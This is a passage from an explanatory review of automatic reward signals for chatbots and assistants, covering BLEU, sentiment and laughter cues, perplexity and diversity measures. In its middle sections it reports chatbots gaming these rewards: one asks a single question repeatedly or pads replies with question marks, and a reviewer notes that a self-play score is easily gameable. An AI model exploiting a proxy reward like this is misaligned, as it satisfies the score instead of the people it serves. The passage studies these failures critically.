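Ramamurthy and colleagues also compared METEOR with a reward model on a different task, writing a sentence that uses a given set of words. They trained the reward model on people's choices between 417 pairs of sentences. In a new round of comparisons, people slightly preferred the output of the system trained with the reward model, choosing it 682 times (54%) against 587 for the system trained with METEOR.

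### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

By 2025 most researchers regarded BLEU as unsuitable for open-ended text. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it in *BLEUBERI* on about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. The conversations had no reference replies, so the team had strong language models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them. The team left out ties and counted how often each score was higher for the answer the user had picked.

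| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which makes BLEU look almost equal to it, but the detailed results give 77.6%. BLEU still comes close, even though it ignores the user's request. Always choosing the longer answer gets 65.1%, which BLEU beats by 9 points and the reward models beat by 12 or 13. BLEU needs good references to do this well. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it scored over 72%, but with one from a very small Qwen model it scored 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer.

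The researchers then trained a model with BLEU as the reward. For each instruction, the model wrote eight answers, and the update compared each answer's score with the average of the eight. They used 5,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks, for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. The reference answers came from existing datasets and were written partly by people and partly by language models. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

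| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references for as many steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The models clearly learned something from BLEU, since random rewards brought no real gain. BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on two of the three models and slightly better on Llama. But simply imitating the same references worked about as well or better, so much of the benefit probably came from having good answers to copy.

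The evidence from people is limited. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen the models' outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model. One judged the BLEU-trained version at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second annotator strictly preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred the BLEU version less often than that. The researchers also removed stock openers before the comparison, though these might annoy people over a long conversation. The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the other began 35% with "Sure!"

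### Why both results can be true

The 2016 and 2025 studies measured agreement differently, which makes the gap between their results look larger than it is. If scores and ratings both followed bell curves, a Spearman correlation of 0.36 would mean that BLEU-2 ranked about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for BLEU in Chang and colleagues' test. The Ubuntu correlation of 0.04 would correspond to 51%, barely better than chance.

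The rest of the gap probably comes from what people were asking for. One Chatbot Arena user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. Any good answer will contain 6.1 billion and text in both languages, so overlap with a good reference reflects correct facts and the requested format. An invitation to the movies barely limits what a good reply can say. Answers to instructions also tend to be longer than tweets, so there are far more n-grams to compare. Five references also cover more of the acceptable wordings than one. Even in Chang and colleagues' data, BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same correct result can be written in many ways.

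Chang and colleagues did not test BLEU as a reward for companion apps or long personal conversations, so their results don't show that it would work well there. Their experiments also show that references with similar agreement with users can produce different training results. A single reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 69.5% agreement, only about three points below one from Claude. But when they trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 instructions, it averaged 42.4 with Claude's references and 34.6 with Gemini's, almost no improvement on the starting model's 34.3. The likely reason is length. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training setup cut off the model's answers at 512, so BLEU would have penalized many of them for being too short, however good they were.

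## What happened when chatbots were trained on sentiment, laughter and repetition scores?

Overlap scores need a reference reply, which a live conversation lacks. Between 2019 and 2020, a group centred on the MIT Media Lab looked for signs of quality in the conversation itself, such as a user's laughter or a bot's repetitiveness. The researchers compared these cues with people's votes, trained chatbots to score well on them, and had new people rate the chatbots.

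### Scoring a chatbot that talks to itself

Judges who see only one reply can miss obvious faults. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bot that answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks fine on its own. In a live chat, the same bot had told a sad user "no" and then apologised in each of its next two messages.

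The team therefore had people chat with 12 bots for at least three turns and rate each one from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. This produced 565 ratings, with 36 to 56 per bot. The bots came in three designs, each with and without extra training to track emotion and meaning. Half were trained on movie scripts and half on Reddit, a discussion website.

The researchers then computed cues $M_i$ from the conversations, including the user's sentiment, the number of words the user typed, and how similar the bot's messages were to the user's. Linear regression found the weights $\lambda_i$ that best predicted the quality ratings:

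$$M_H = M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i.$$

To score each bot, the researchers fitted the weights without using any of that bot's conversations. They then had the bot talk to itself (self-play) for 100 conversations of ten turns each and averaged the predicted quality. Across the 12 bots, these predictions correlated above 0.7 with people's quality ratings and above 0.8 with their empathy ratings. Correlations for earlier automatic scores were below 0.5.

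With only 12 bots, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. In the published averages, bots trained on Reddit got higher quality ratings than bots trained on movies, and training source alone has a correlation of 0.83 with those ratings. The hybrid score may have reflected little more than this difference. The correlation also compares whole bots, so it is weak evidence about whether the score could choose the better of two replies.

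Ghandeharioun and colleagues intended the score for evaluating finished bots. They advised anyone who wanted to train on it to have the bot talk to a different bot or to a fixed copy of itself. In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer called the score "easily gameable", because a bot that writes both sides of a conversation can choose to ask only questions it answers well. The reviewer added that a bot trained with reinforcement learning might learn such tricks even if no developer intended them. The researchers thought combining conflicting cues would make the score harder to exploit.

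### Which cues matched people's votes

For the next experiments, Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 bots online and gave users buttons to vote individual replies up or down. They collected 46,061 exchanges and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid input. From these they computed 30 cues, many of them based on research into human conversation. The main kinds were:

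- Sentiment: DeepMoji's weighted emoji score, computed either for the bot's reply or for the user's next message.
- Sentiment change: whether the most positive point of the conversation came after the most negative one.
- Laughter: the number of strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message.
- Questions: half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.
- Repetition: the number of words that the bot used more than once, within one message or within the whole conversation, ignoring stopwords. The researchers counted this as a negative.
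- Similarity: how many words the bot's reply shared with the user's message, and how close the two were in meaning.
- Length: the number of words in the user's answer or the bot's reply, and the number of turns in the conversation.

To measure closeness in meaning, a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns each message into a vector (a list of numbers). The cue is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

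The laughter count depends on how carefully the program treats word boundaries, because a literal search for "ha" would also find it in "what" and "that". For conversation length, reply $n$ in a conversation of $N$ turns receives a reward of $\gamma^{N-n}N$, where $\gamma$ is a discount. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the value the team used elsewhere in training, the ninth reply of a ten-turn conversation gets 5 points and the first gets 0.02, so most of the credit goes to the replies just before the user left.

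Upvoted replies had higher average scores for the bot's and the user's sentiment, the user's laughter, both kinds of similarity and low repetition. They did not score higher on average for conversation length or word rarity. The evidence on questions is unclear because the main text lists them among the cues that matched the votes, but the appendix omits them from its list. The appendix also lists the bot's own laughter as a matching cue, although the final reward leaves it out.

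Users rarely voted, and each vote rated only one reply. We would expect some match between laughter and votes, because a user who has just typed "haha" is in a good mood when deciding whether to vote. The match doesn't show that a bot can learn to be funny from the laughter score.

### The combined reward for one exchange

The researchers added eight cues together, with weights that sum to 1. For example, suppose a user writes "i had a rough day at work". One bot asks "oh no, what happened at work?", and the user answers "haha my boss spilled coffee on the printer". Another bot says "what a rough day at work?", and the user answers "um, yes".

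The sentiment and meaning scores in the table are invented, since real ones would come from neural networks. Word similarity is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the user's first message.

| Cue | Weight | "oh no, what happened at work?" | "what a rough day at work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| User laughter | 0.10 | 2 | 0 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
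| Word similarity | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Bot question | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Bot sentiment | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Repetition in the conversation | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition in the message | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined reward | | 0.45 | 0.34 |

The sensible reply scores higher only because the user laughed. Without the two points for "haha", it would score 0.25, less than the reply that repeats the user's words. Laughter was extremely rare in the team's chats, so most comparisons would depend on the other cues.

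A cue with a smaller weight can still have a larger effect, because the cues have different ranges. A long "hahahahaha" counts as five, for example, while similarity can't exceed 1. The team tried only three sets of weights and chose among them by chatting with the resulting bots.

### Learning from recordings

The bots learned from the recorded exchanges instead of talking to people during training, so the researchers could inspect a bot before the public talked to it. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, has a particular weakness.

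The basic method, Q-learning, trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow from each possible next word:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next word, $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the text after adding the word. The maximum tends to pick words whose value the network has overestimated. Suppose 20,000 words are all equally good, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 0.4 too high. A bot in live training would try that word and discover the error, but one that learns from fixed recordings may never do so.

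The team reduced this problem by making five estimates with different parts of the network switched off and using the lowest. They also added a KL penalty, so that each word's contribution became

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability for the word, $\pi$ is the trained bot's probability and $c$ is 2. Suppose the original model gave a word a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained bot gives it 1 in 2. Each time the bot picks that word, the two log terms add up to −6.2. It would take 12.4 points of reward to make up for this, and the better reply in the example earned 0.45.

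Without the penalty, the bot produced the padded questions described in the first section. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) includes a chat from an earlier round of training where the bot asked, "where did you say to me?" When the user thanked it, the bot repeated the opening words of its first message.

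Questions made up only about 16% of the weight in that round's reward. Most of the rest depended on how the user responded, such as by laughing or typing a longer answer, but the bot could add a question mark to any message. Combining several cues therefore didn't prevent exploitation, because the bot could still raise its reward through the easiest one.

With the penalty, the bot used more natural English and shifted towards polite, supportive and cheerful phrases. It answered the same opening message by saying how glad it was to see the user. It still had trouble following a conversation. When the user praised it for doing a good job, it answered "that's really nice to me".

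### Ratings by training method

In the main test, 80 crowdworkers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and gave 600 sets of ratings on seven-point scales. The table covers bots trained on the combined reward, with 40 ratings per bot. The total is the sum of the five ratings. The last column shows users' reactions during these chats, such as positive sentiment and laughter, in standard deviations from the average.

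| Training | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, lowest of five estimates | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning, words sampled from the original model | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
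| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The Ψ-learning variant replaces the maximum with a smoother average, which reduces overestimation. The two bots with a KL penalty did significantly better in total than the bots without one. This is good evidence that the penalty helps, at least when training on a small set of recordings.

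But people preferred the starting model to all of the trained bots. Its lead in total ratings over both penalised bots is too large to put down to chance, although its lead in quality over the better one could be due to chance. Users also gave the starting model more upvotes than they gave any trained bot.

The last two columns differ mainly in where they rank the starting model, which had the highest total but drew less favourable reactions than either penalised bot. The Ψ-learning bot drew the most favourable reactions from users, which much of its reward measured, but its total was 4.7 points below the starting model's. Its training worked as intended on those cues, so a failure to learn can't fully explain the low ratings. Jaques and colleagues had already concluded from their earlier round that maximising these rewards was an imperfect proxy for people's judgements of quality.

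Diversity dropped the most. The researchers suspected that the bots had narrowed their conversation to the few topics and phrases that had earned high rewards in the recordings. The transcripts contained more repetition after training than before, even though the two repetition terms made up 30% of the reward's weight.

### Ratings by reward

To test each cue separately, the researchers trained eight more bots, each on a single reward. All eight used the KL penalty, Ψ-learning and cautious estimates.

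| Reward | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.90 | 2.38 | 3.23 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| Word similarity | 2.58 | 3.53 | 2.98 | 2.45 | 3.08 | 14.60 | −0.18 |
| User laughter | 2.53 | 3.38 | 3.05 | 2.25 | 3.08 | 14.28 | 0.01 |
| Users' votes | 2.53 | 3.43 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 3.30 | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| Low repetition | 2.48 | 3.78 | 2.95 | 2.63 | 3.65 | 15.48 | 0.05 |
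| Bot questions | 2.43 | 3.65 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.70 | 14.05 | 0.09 |
| Similarity in meaning | 2.05 | 3.65 | 2.38 | 2.03 | 2.75 | 12.85 | −0.11 |
| Bot sentiment | 1.90 | 3.20 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 3.20 | 12.05 | 0.14 |

The paper reports that rewarding user sentiment gave the highest quality rating and rewarding low repetition gave the highest total. Neither lead is strong evidence that one reward is better, since the margins of error are about half a point for quality and two points for the total. The results show more clearly that bot sentiment and similarity in meaning did worse than the other six rewards, though even some of those gaps could be due to chance.

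The bot trained on its own sentiment was rated low for quality, as the first section described, but it drew the most favourable reactions of the eight bots. Perhaps people reply warmly to a cheerful message out of politeness, even when they think poorly of the conversation.

The bot trained to avoid repeating itself got 2.95 for diversity, more than a point below the starting model. It also got the highest empathy rating of the eight, although its reward didn't measure empathy. This could be a halo effect, since a bot that repeats itself less may seem more attentive, but the difference in empathy from the starting model is small enough to be chance.

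Jaques and colleagues also claim that implicit signals of enjoyment work better than explicit votes, which users give too rarely. Their ratings hardly support this. The chatbot trained on user sentiment scored 0.07 points higher on quality than the one trained on votes, but its total score was lower. The chatbot trained on laughter tied with the vote-trained one on quality and also had a lower total. The practical argument for implicit signals is stronger, because every message has a sentiment score but few have a vote.

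Each of the eight single-reward bots got a higher total rating than the bot trained on the combined reward with the same method. Combining the rewards may have made the bot worse, but different people probably rated the two sets of bots, so harsher raters could account for some of the gap. Each worker rated either seven or eight bots, and each bot got 40 ratings, which is consistent with a separate group of 40 workers for each table. Comparisons between the single-reward bots and the starting model have the same weakness.

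The earlier round used a different starting model, a smaller set of 14,232 exchanges and 90 workers, who gave 718 ratings. User sentiment again produced the highest quality rating of the eight single rewards, but its 2.47 was below the starting model's 3.11. Laughter got 1.96. The combined reward in that round gave more than a quarter of its weight to conversation length and the number of words users typed, and the later version dropped both. The bot trained to draw longer answers from users didn't get the longest ones. Training on laughter made a bot unusually supportive and cheerful, perhaps because the recordings contained too few laughs to learn from.

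User sentiment is the most promising of these cues because it did best in both rounds, though training on it never improved on the starting model. The models used limit what else we can conclude. The main one had about 77 million parameters, kept only five messages of context, and scored 2.65 out of 7 before any reinforcement learning. The researchers trained each bot for about half an hour, then chatted with the saved versions to choose which to test. Penalizing repetition may have mattered more for models this weak than it would for a current assistant, which seldom gets stuck on one phrase.

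### The same reward with a different training method

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2020), Saleh, Jaques and colleagues trained bots on new conversations instead of recordings. Each bot talked to a fixed copy of itself for three turns per side. No user was present, so all five rewards came from the generated text: positive sentiment, questions, low repetition, similarity in meaning and low toxicity. The question reward now required both a question word and a question mark.

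The team compared two training methods. Their bots first chose a vector that represented roughly what the next message would say, then wrote the message word by word. REINFORCE, an algorithm based on the update described in the first section, adjusted the word choices. The team's own method, VHRL, also adjusted the choice of vector, so that the reward could affect the message as a whole. The team recruited 100 crowdworkers for this test and a second one. Ratings again ran from 1 to 7.

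| Reward | Quality, REINFORCE | Quality, VHRL | Diversity, REINFORCE | Diversity, VHRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | 2.71 | 2.51 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Sentiment | 2.80 | 2.72 | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| Low toxicity | 2.71 | 2.76 | 4.06 | 4.34 |
| Low repetition | 2.74 | 3.00 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Questions | 2.39 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 4.47 |

The worst and best bots were both rewarded for asking questions. The worst, trained with REINFORCE, learned to ask one question over and over, and it earned more reward than the best, trained with VHRL. In the printed samples, the VHRL bot asked what the user did for fun and what music they liked, with an occasional statement in between. Similarly, when See and colleagues varied how often a chatbot asked questions, people liked frequent questions but preferred some replies without one.

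The worst bot also had the longest conversations, at 13.0 on the paper's measure of chat length. The VHRL bot trained against repetition had the shortest, at 10.7, but the second-highest quality. Saleh and colleagues treat chat length as a sign of engagement, but here it would have been a poor guide to which bot people rated higher.

The VHRL question bot also beat the starting model on every rating, including quality (3.27 against 2.84). The paper lists the question bot's total as 14.14, below the starting model's 14.27, but its four ratings add up to 15.48. The improvement is still uncertain, because the starting model's ratings come from the other test, the tables give no margins of error, and this was the best of ten bots. If the margins were similar to those in the earlier experiments, the 0.43 difference in quality could be due to chance.

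For the second test, Saleh and colleagues trained bots on a weighted sum of all five rewards. They first put the rewards on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Low repetition had a weight of 0.50, questions 0.25, sentiment 0.15, and similarity and low toxicity 0.05 each.

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
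| None (starting model) | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 |
| Offline Ψ-learning | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 |
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 |
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 |

Saleh and colleagues report that VHRL improved people's overall judgement of the conversation, but quality rose by only 0.07 points and the sum of the four ratings by 0.22, while diversity fell slightly. A safer conclusion is that VHRL raised the rewards without making the conversations noticeably worse, which the offline method had failed to do.

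Raising the score can be enough when it measures something a developer wants anyway. The starting model swore in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two-thirds. But the bot didn't learn to handle an insult. When a user called it an idiot, it answered "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me."

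## Do fluency and diversity scores measure what people notice?

A policy can get a high sentiment score with replies that are ungrammatical or all alike, so researchers also score fluency and diversity. Fluency scores usually come from a language model's probabilities, and diversity scores usually count repeated words. Both are easy to compute because they need no human ratings.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a reply of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ in a conversation $x$, it is

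$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives the three words of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as it would be if each word were one of four equally likely options. Predictable text has low perplexity, and the minimum is 1.

Researchers test a chatbot by computing its perplexity on replies that people wrote, which shows how well it predicts what people say. They also score the fluency of a chatbot's reply by computing the reply's perplexity under a separate language model, because garbled sentences are improbable. But an unusual word that suits the conversation also raises perplexity, while "I don't know" has low perplexity after almost any message. A policy trained to lower the perplexity of its replies would therefore tend towards stock phrases.

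Some of the best evidence for the first use comes from Meena, a chatbot that Google trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as an answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other messages. The researchers averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies.

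They needed to ask both whether a reply made sense and whether it was specific, because a dull bot can do well on the first question. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. None of the dull bot's replies were specific, so the average of its two scores was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

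The researchers then compared versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. In live chats, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the versions' average scores. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.96, far stronger than any researchers had found for word overlap. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%, and people scored 86%.

However, all these versions learned from the same conversations and chose their replies in the same way. A larger or longer-trained version probably improved in many ways at once, and perplexity may just have tracked that general improvement. The correlation also holds only between whole systems, not for single replies.

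Adiwardana and colleagues later raised Meena's score from 72% to 79% without changing the underlying model, so its perplexity stayed the same. Adjusting how Meena sampled words added two points. Most of the rest came from a rule that discarded replies too similar to an earlier message. About a third of live conversations with the earlier version had contained such repetition towards the end. In one, Meena said five times that it would love to go to Japan, and it kept doing so after the user asked whether it was lying.

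Choosing more probable replies helped Meena avoid bad ones, but maximising probability worked poorly. Meena normally wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the most probable one, which scored about ten points higher than writing a single reply. Picking the most probable of 400 produced replies that made less sense than picking from 20. The researchers also tried beam search, a procedure that looks for the most probable reply directly. When they asked Meena why it liked the ocean, the top ten results were all variations on "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

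### What a fluency score still tells

Scores for the fluency of replies have a weaker record. Across the ten chatbots that Ji and colleagues tested, a score based on how well a language model could guess hidden words in the replies correlated at −0.37 with people's fluency ratings. Ten chatbots are too few to distinguish this from zero, but it isn't evidence that the score works. The correlation may be negative because the chatbots people found most fluent picked their replies from a store of messages written by people, and human writing is often less predictable than a simple chatbot's.

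In *MME-CRS*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a fluency classifier on ordinary sentences and on sentences damaged by shuffling, dropping or repeating words. They combined it with scores for relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity, and won a competition for automatic dialogue evaluation. The combined score's average correlation with human ratings was 0.310. Without the fluency classifier it was 0.303, and without the relevance and topic coherence scores it was 0.111. Even with ratings of grammar, the combined score's correlations were only 0.09 and 0.22 on two datasets, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 for ratings of relevance.

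The figures are probably low because fluency varied little among the replies. Current assistants are fluent nearly all the time, so a fluency score is of little use for choosing between two of their replies. It can still help detect problems during training. A sharp rise in perplexity may mean that the policy has started to write gibberish, as some of the MIT bots did without a KL penalty, while a sharp fall may mean that it is repeating a few stock phrases.

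### Counting distinct words

The simplest diversity score is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams in a set of replies divided by the total number of words. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the replies, with each scored against all the others as references. A high self-BLEU means the replies are alike. The table shows both scores for three invented sets of replies, each containing 12 words.

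| Replies | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." "I don't know what you mean." "I don't know." | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| "Yes, I love football." "We could leave after lunch." "My sister plays." | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Purple seven the." "Ladder quickly moth under of spoon." "Cloud is tax." | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the dull set, six different words among 12 give a distinct-1 of 0.50. Both scores separate the dull replies from the varied ones, but neither separates the varied replies from gibberish. Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, because words like "the" recur, so using it to compare two chatbots is fair only if they have written about the same amount.

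### Which repetition a user can notice

Researchers use "diversity" for several properties, and users aren't equally likely to notice a lack of each:

- Variety within a reply. Anyone who reads "I like it, I like it, I like it" sees the fault at once.
- Variety within a conversation. A user notices after a few turns that the chatbot keeps returning to Japan. This was the fault that mattered most in the experiments of See and colleagues, and the MIT group penalised it directly.
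- Variety across answers to the same prompt. If a thousand people ask for a bedtime story and all get one about a brave little fox, each of them sees only one story. A parent who asks every night would notice.

Adiwardana and colleagues chose not to measure diversity separately, because doing so requires a set of replies and a chatbot's first reply matters most in conversation. More variety across answers can also make a conversation worse. A chatbot that has said it likes science fiction shouldn't answer the next question by saying it doesn't like movies, even if both answers are plausible on their own.

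Researchers usually compute distinct-n over replies to many different messages, so it mainly detects a bot that says the same thing to everyone. A bot with a high score can still repeat itself within a conversation.

### Rewards for keeping a conversation going

The 2016 reward of Li and colleagues combined the three terms described in the first section. For a reply $a$, the term that discouraged replies likely to draw a dull answer was

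$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a),$$

where $S$ is the list of eight dull answers and $N_s$ the number of words in answer $s$. For example, "I'm 16, why are you asking?" should earn more than "I'm 16."

To reward new information, the researchers turned a speaker's two latest messages into vectors and set the reward to $r_2 = -\log\cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$. The reward is 0 for identical messages, 0.69 at a cosine of 0.5, and 4.6 at a cosine of 0.01. It keeps growing as the messages become less related, so it also favours abrupt changes of subject.

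The coherence reward was meant to counteract this:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid x) + \frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a).$$

The first term is the negative logarithm of the reply's perplexity. The second uses a model trained in reverse, which estimates how probable the other speaker's last message $q$ is, given the reply. Suppose someone asks "Do you play football?" and the two terms are −1 and −4 for "I don't know", but −2 and −1.5 for "Yes, I love football!" The dull reply is more probable, but the question is harder to predict from it, so its total is lower (−5 versus −3.5).

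The researchers compared the trained chatbot with an ordinary one and with one that used only the coherence idea, to choose among candidate replies.

| Measure | Ordinary | Coherence only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Turns before the conversation stalled | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |

The last row is weak evidence that the conversations were better. The researchers counted a conversation as stalled when a bot gave one of the eight dull answers or largely repeated itself, and the rewards had already penalised both.

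Human judges compared the fully trained chatbot with the coherence-only one. For single replies, they preferred the fully trained chatbot 40% of the time and the other 36%, with the rest ties. For five-turn conversations, they preferred it 72% of the time and the other 12%, so the improvement was much easier to notice over several turns. But the judges read conversations between two copies of the bot, which is also how it had trained. The study didn't test whether people would enjoy talking to it.

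The rewards did not prevent some faults. Two copies of the bot could ask each other's name and age endlessly, because the repetition penalty compared each message only with the same speaker's previous one. The bot also sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic, as we'd expect from the reward for new information.

### Ten answers to the same question

Current assistants rarely get stuck in such loops, and recent research has focused on variety across answers. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models. Most of the prompts came from ChatGPT users. The researchers counted two answers as different only if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names didn't count.

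The researchers labelled pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier to apply it. BLEU and ROUGE matched the labels poorly, so self-BLEU is probably a poor measure of variety that is useful to people. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, and 71% according to the appendix.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. They consider themselves a fairly uniform group, so the wider public would probably vary more.

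The models could produce more variety when prompted for it. When asked for a different answer, with the earlier ones still in the conversation, three leading models gave answers about as varied as those of the eight researchers. Telling a model in advance to give unique answers helped only a little. It's unclear how much variety people want. Someone buying one car may be better off getting the same good recommendation every time.

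### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching to another assistant might not help much either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning by taking the cosine between their vectors. For a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

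Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they get a high cosine similarity even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains only part of their similarity.

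Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers listed several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. The answers still varied strikingly little, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so we don't know how often people would have chosen a river.

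### When raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models on answers to open-ended requests. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. They then correlated the average ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, scores from four language models acting as judges, and perplexities from 56 language models. All three measures matched people's judgments less closely on answers of similar quality and on answers the raters disagreed about.

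Part of this drop would occur even if the scores were equally accurate everywhere. Correlations shrink when ratings vary less, and answers of similar quality have similar ratings by definition. If the correlation were 0.6 over all answers and the ratings in a subset varied half as much, the same scoring errors would give a correlation of about 0.35. Average ratings also vary less among answers that divide raters, because ratings spread across the whole scale average out near the middle. The smallest of these subsets also contained only about 15 answers.

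The finding still matters for training, because a policy has to choose among good answers however small the differences are. Suppose 13 of 25 people prefer the first of two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this 52% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.08. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would choose the first one 69% of the time. If the reward model wrongly put the difference at 1 point, the policy would almost never give the second answer, even though people are almost evenly split.

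Raters could add to this through typicality bias, a preference for text that feels familiar even when it's no better. Suppose they add $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to an answer's true value $r^*$. The optimal policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the exponent is 6. If two equally good answers had probabilities of 60% and 40% before training, they would have about 92% and 8% afterwards. A small bias could therefore have a large effect, but the formula doesn't tell us how strong the bias is in real raters.

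These calculations could plausibly explain the lack of variety in current assistants. But neither *NoveltyBench* nor *Artificial Hivemind* compared the same models before and after preference training, so their results can't separate the effect of preference training from that of similar training data.

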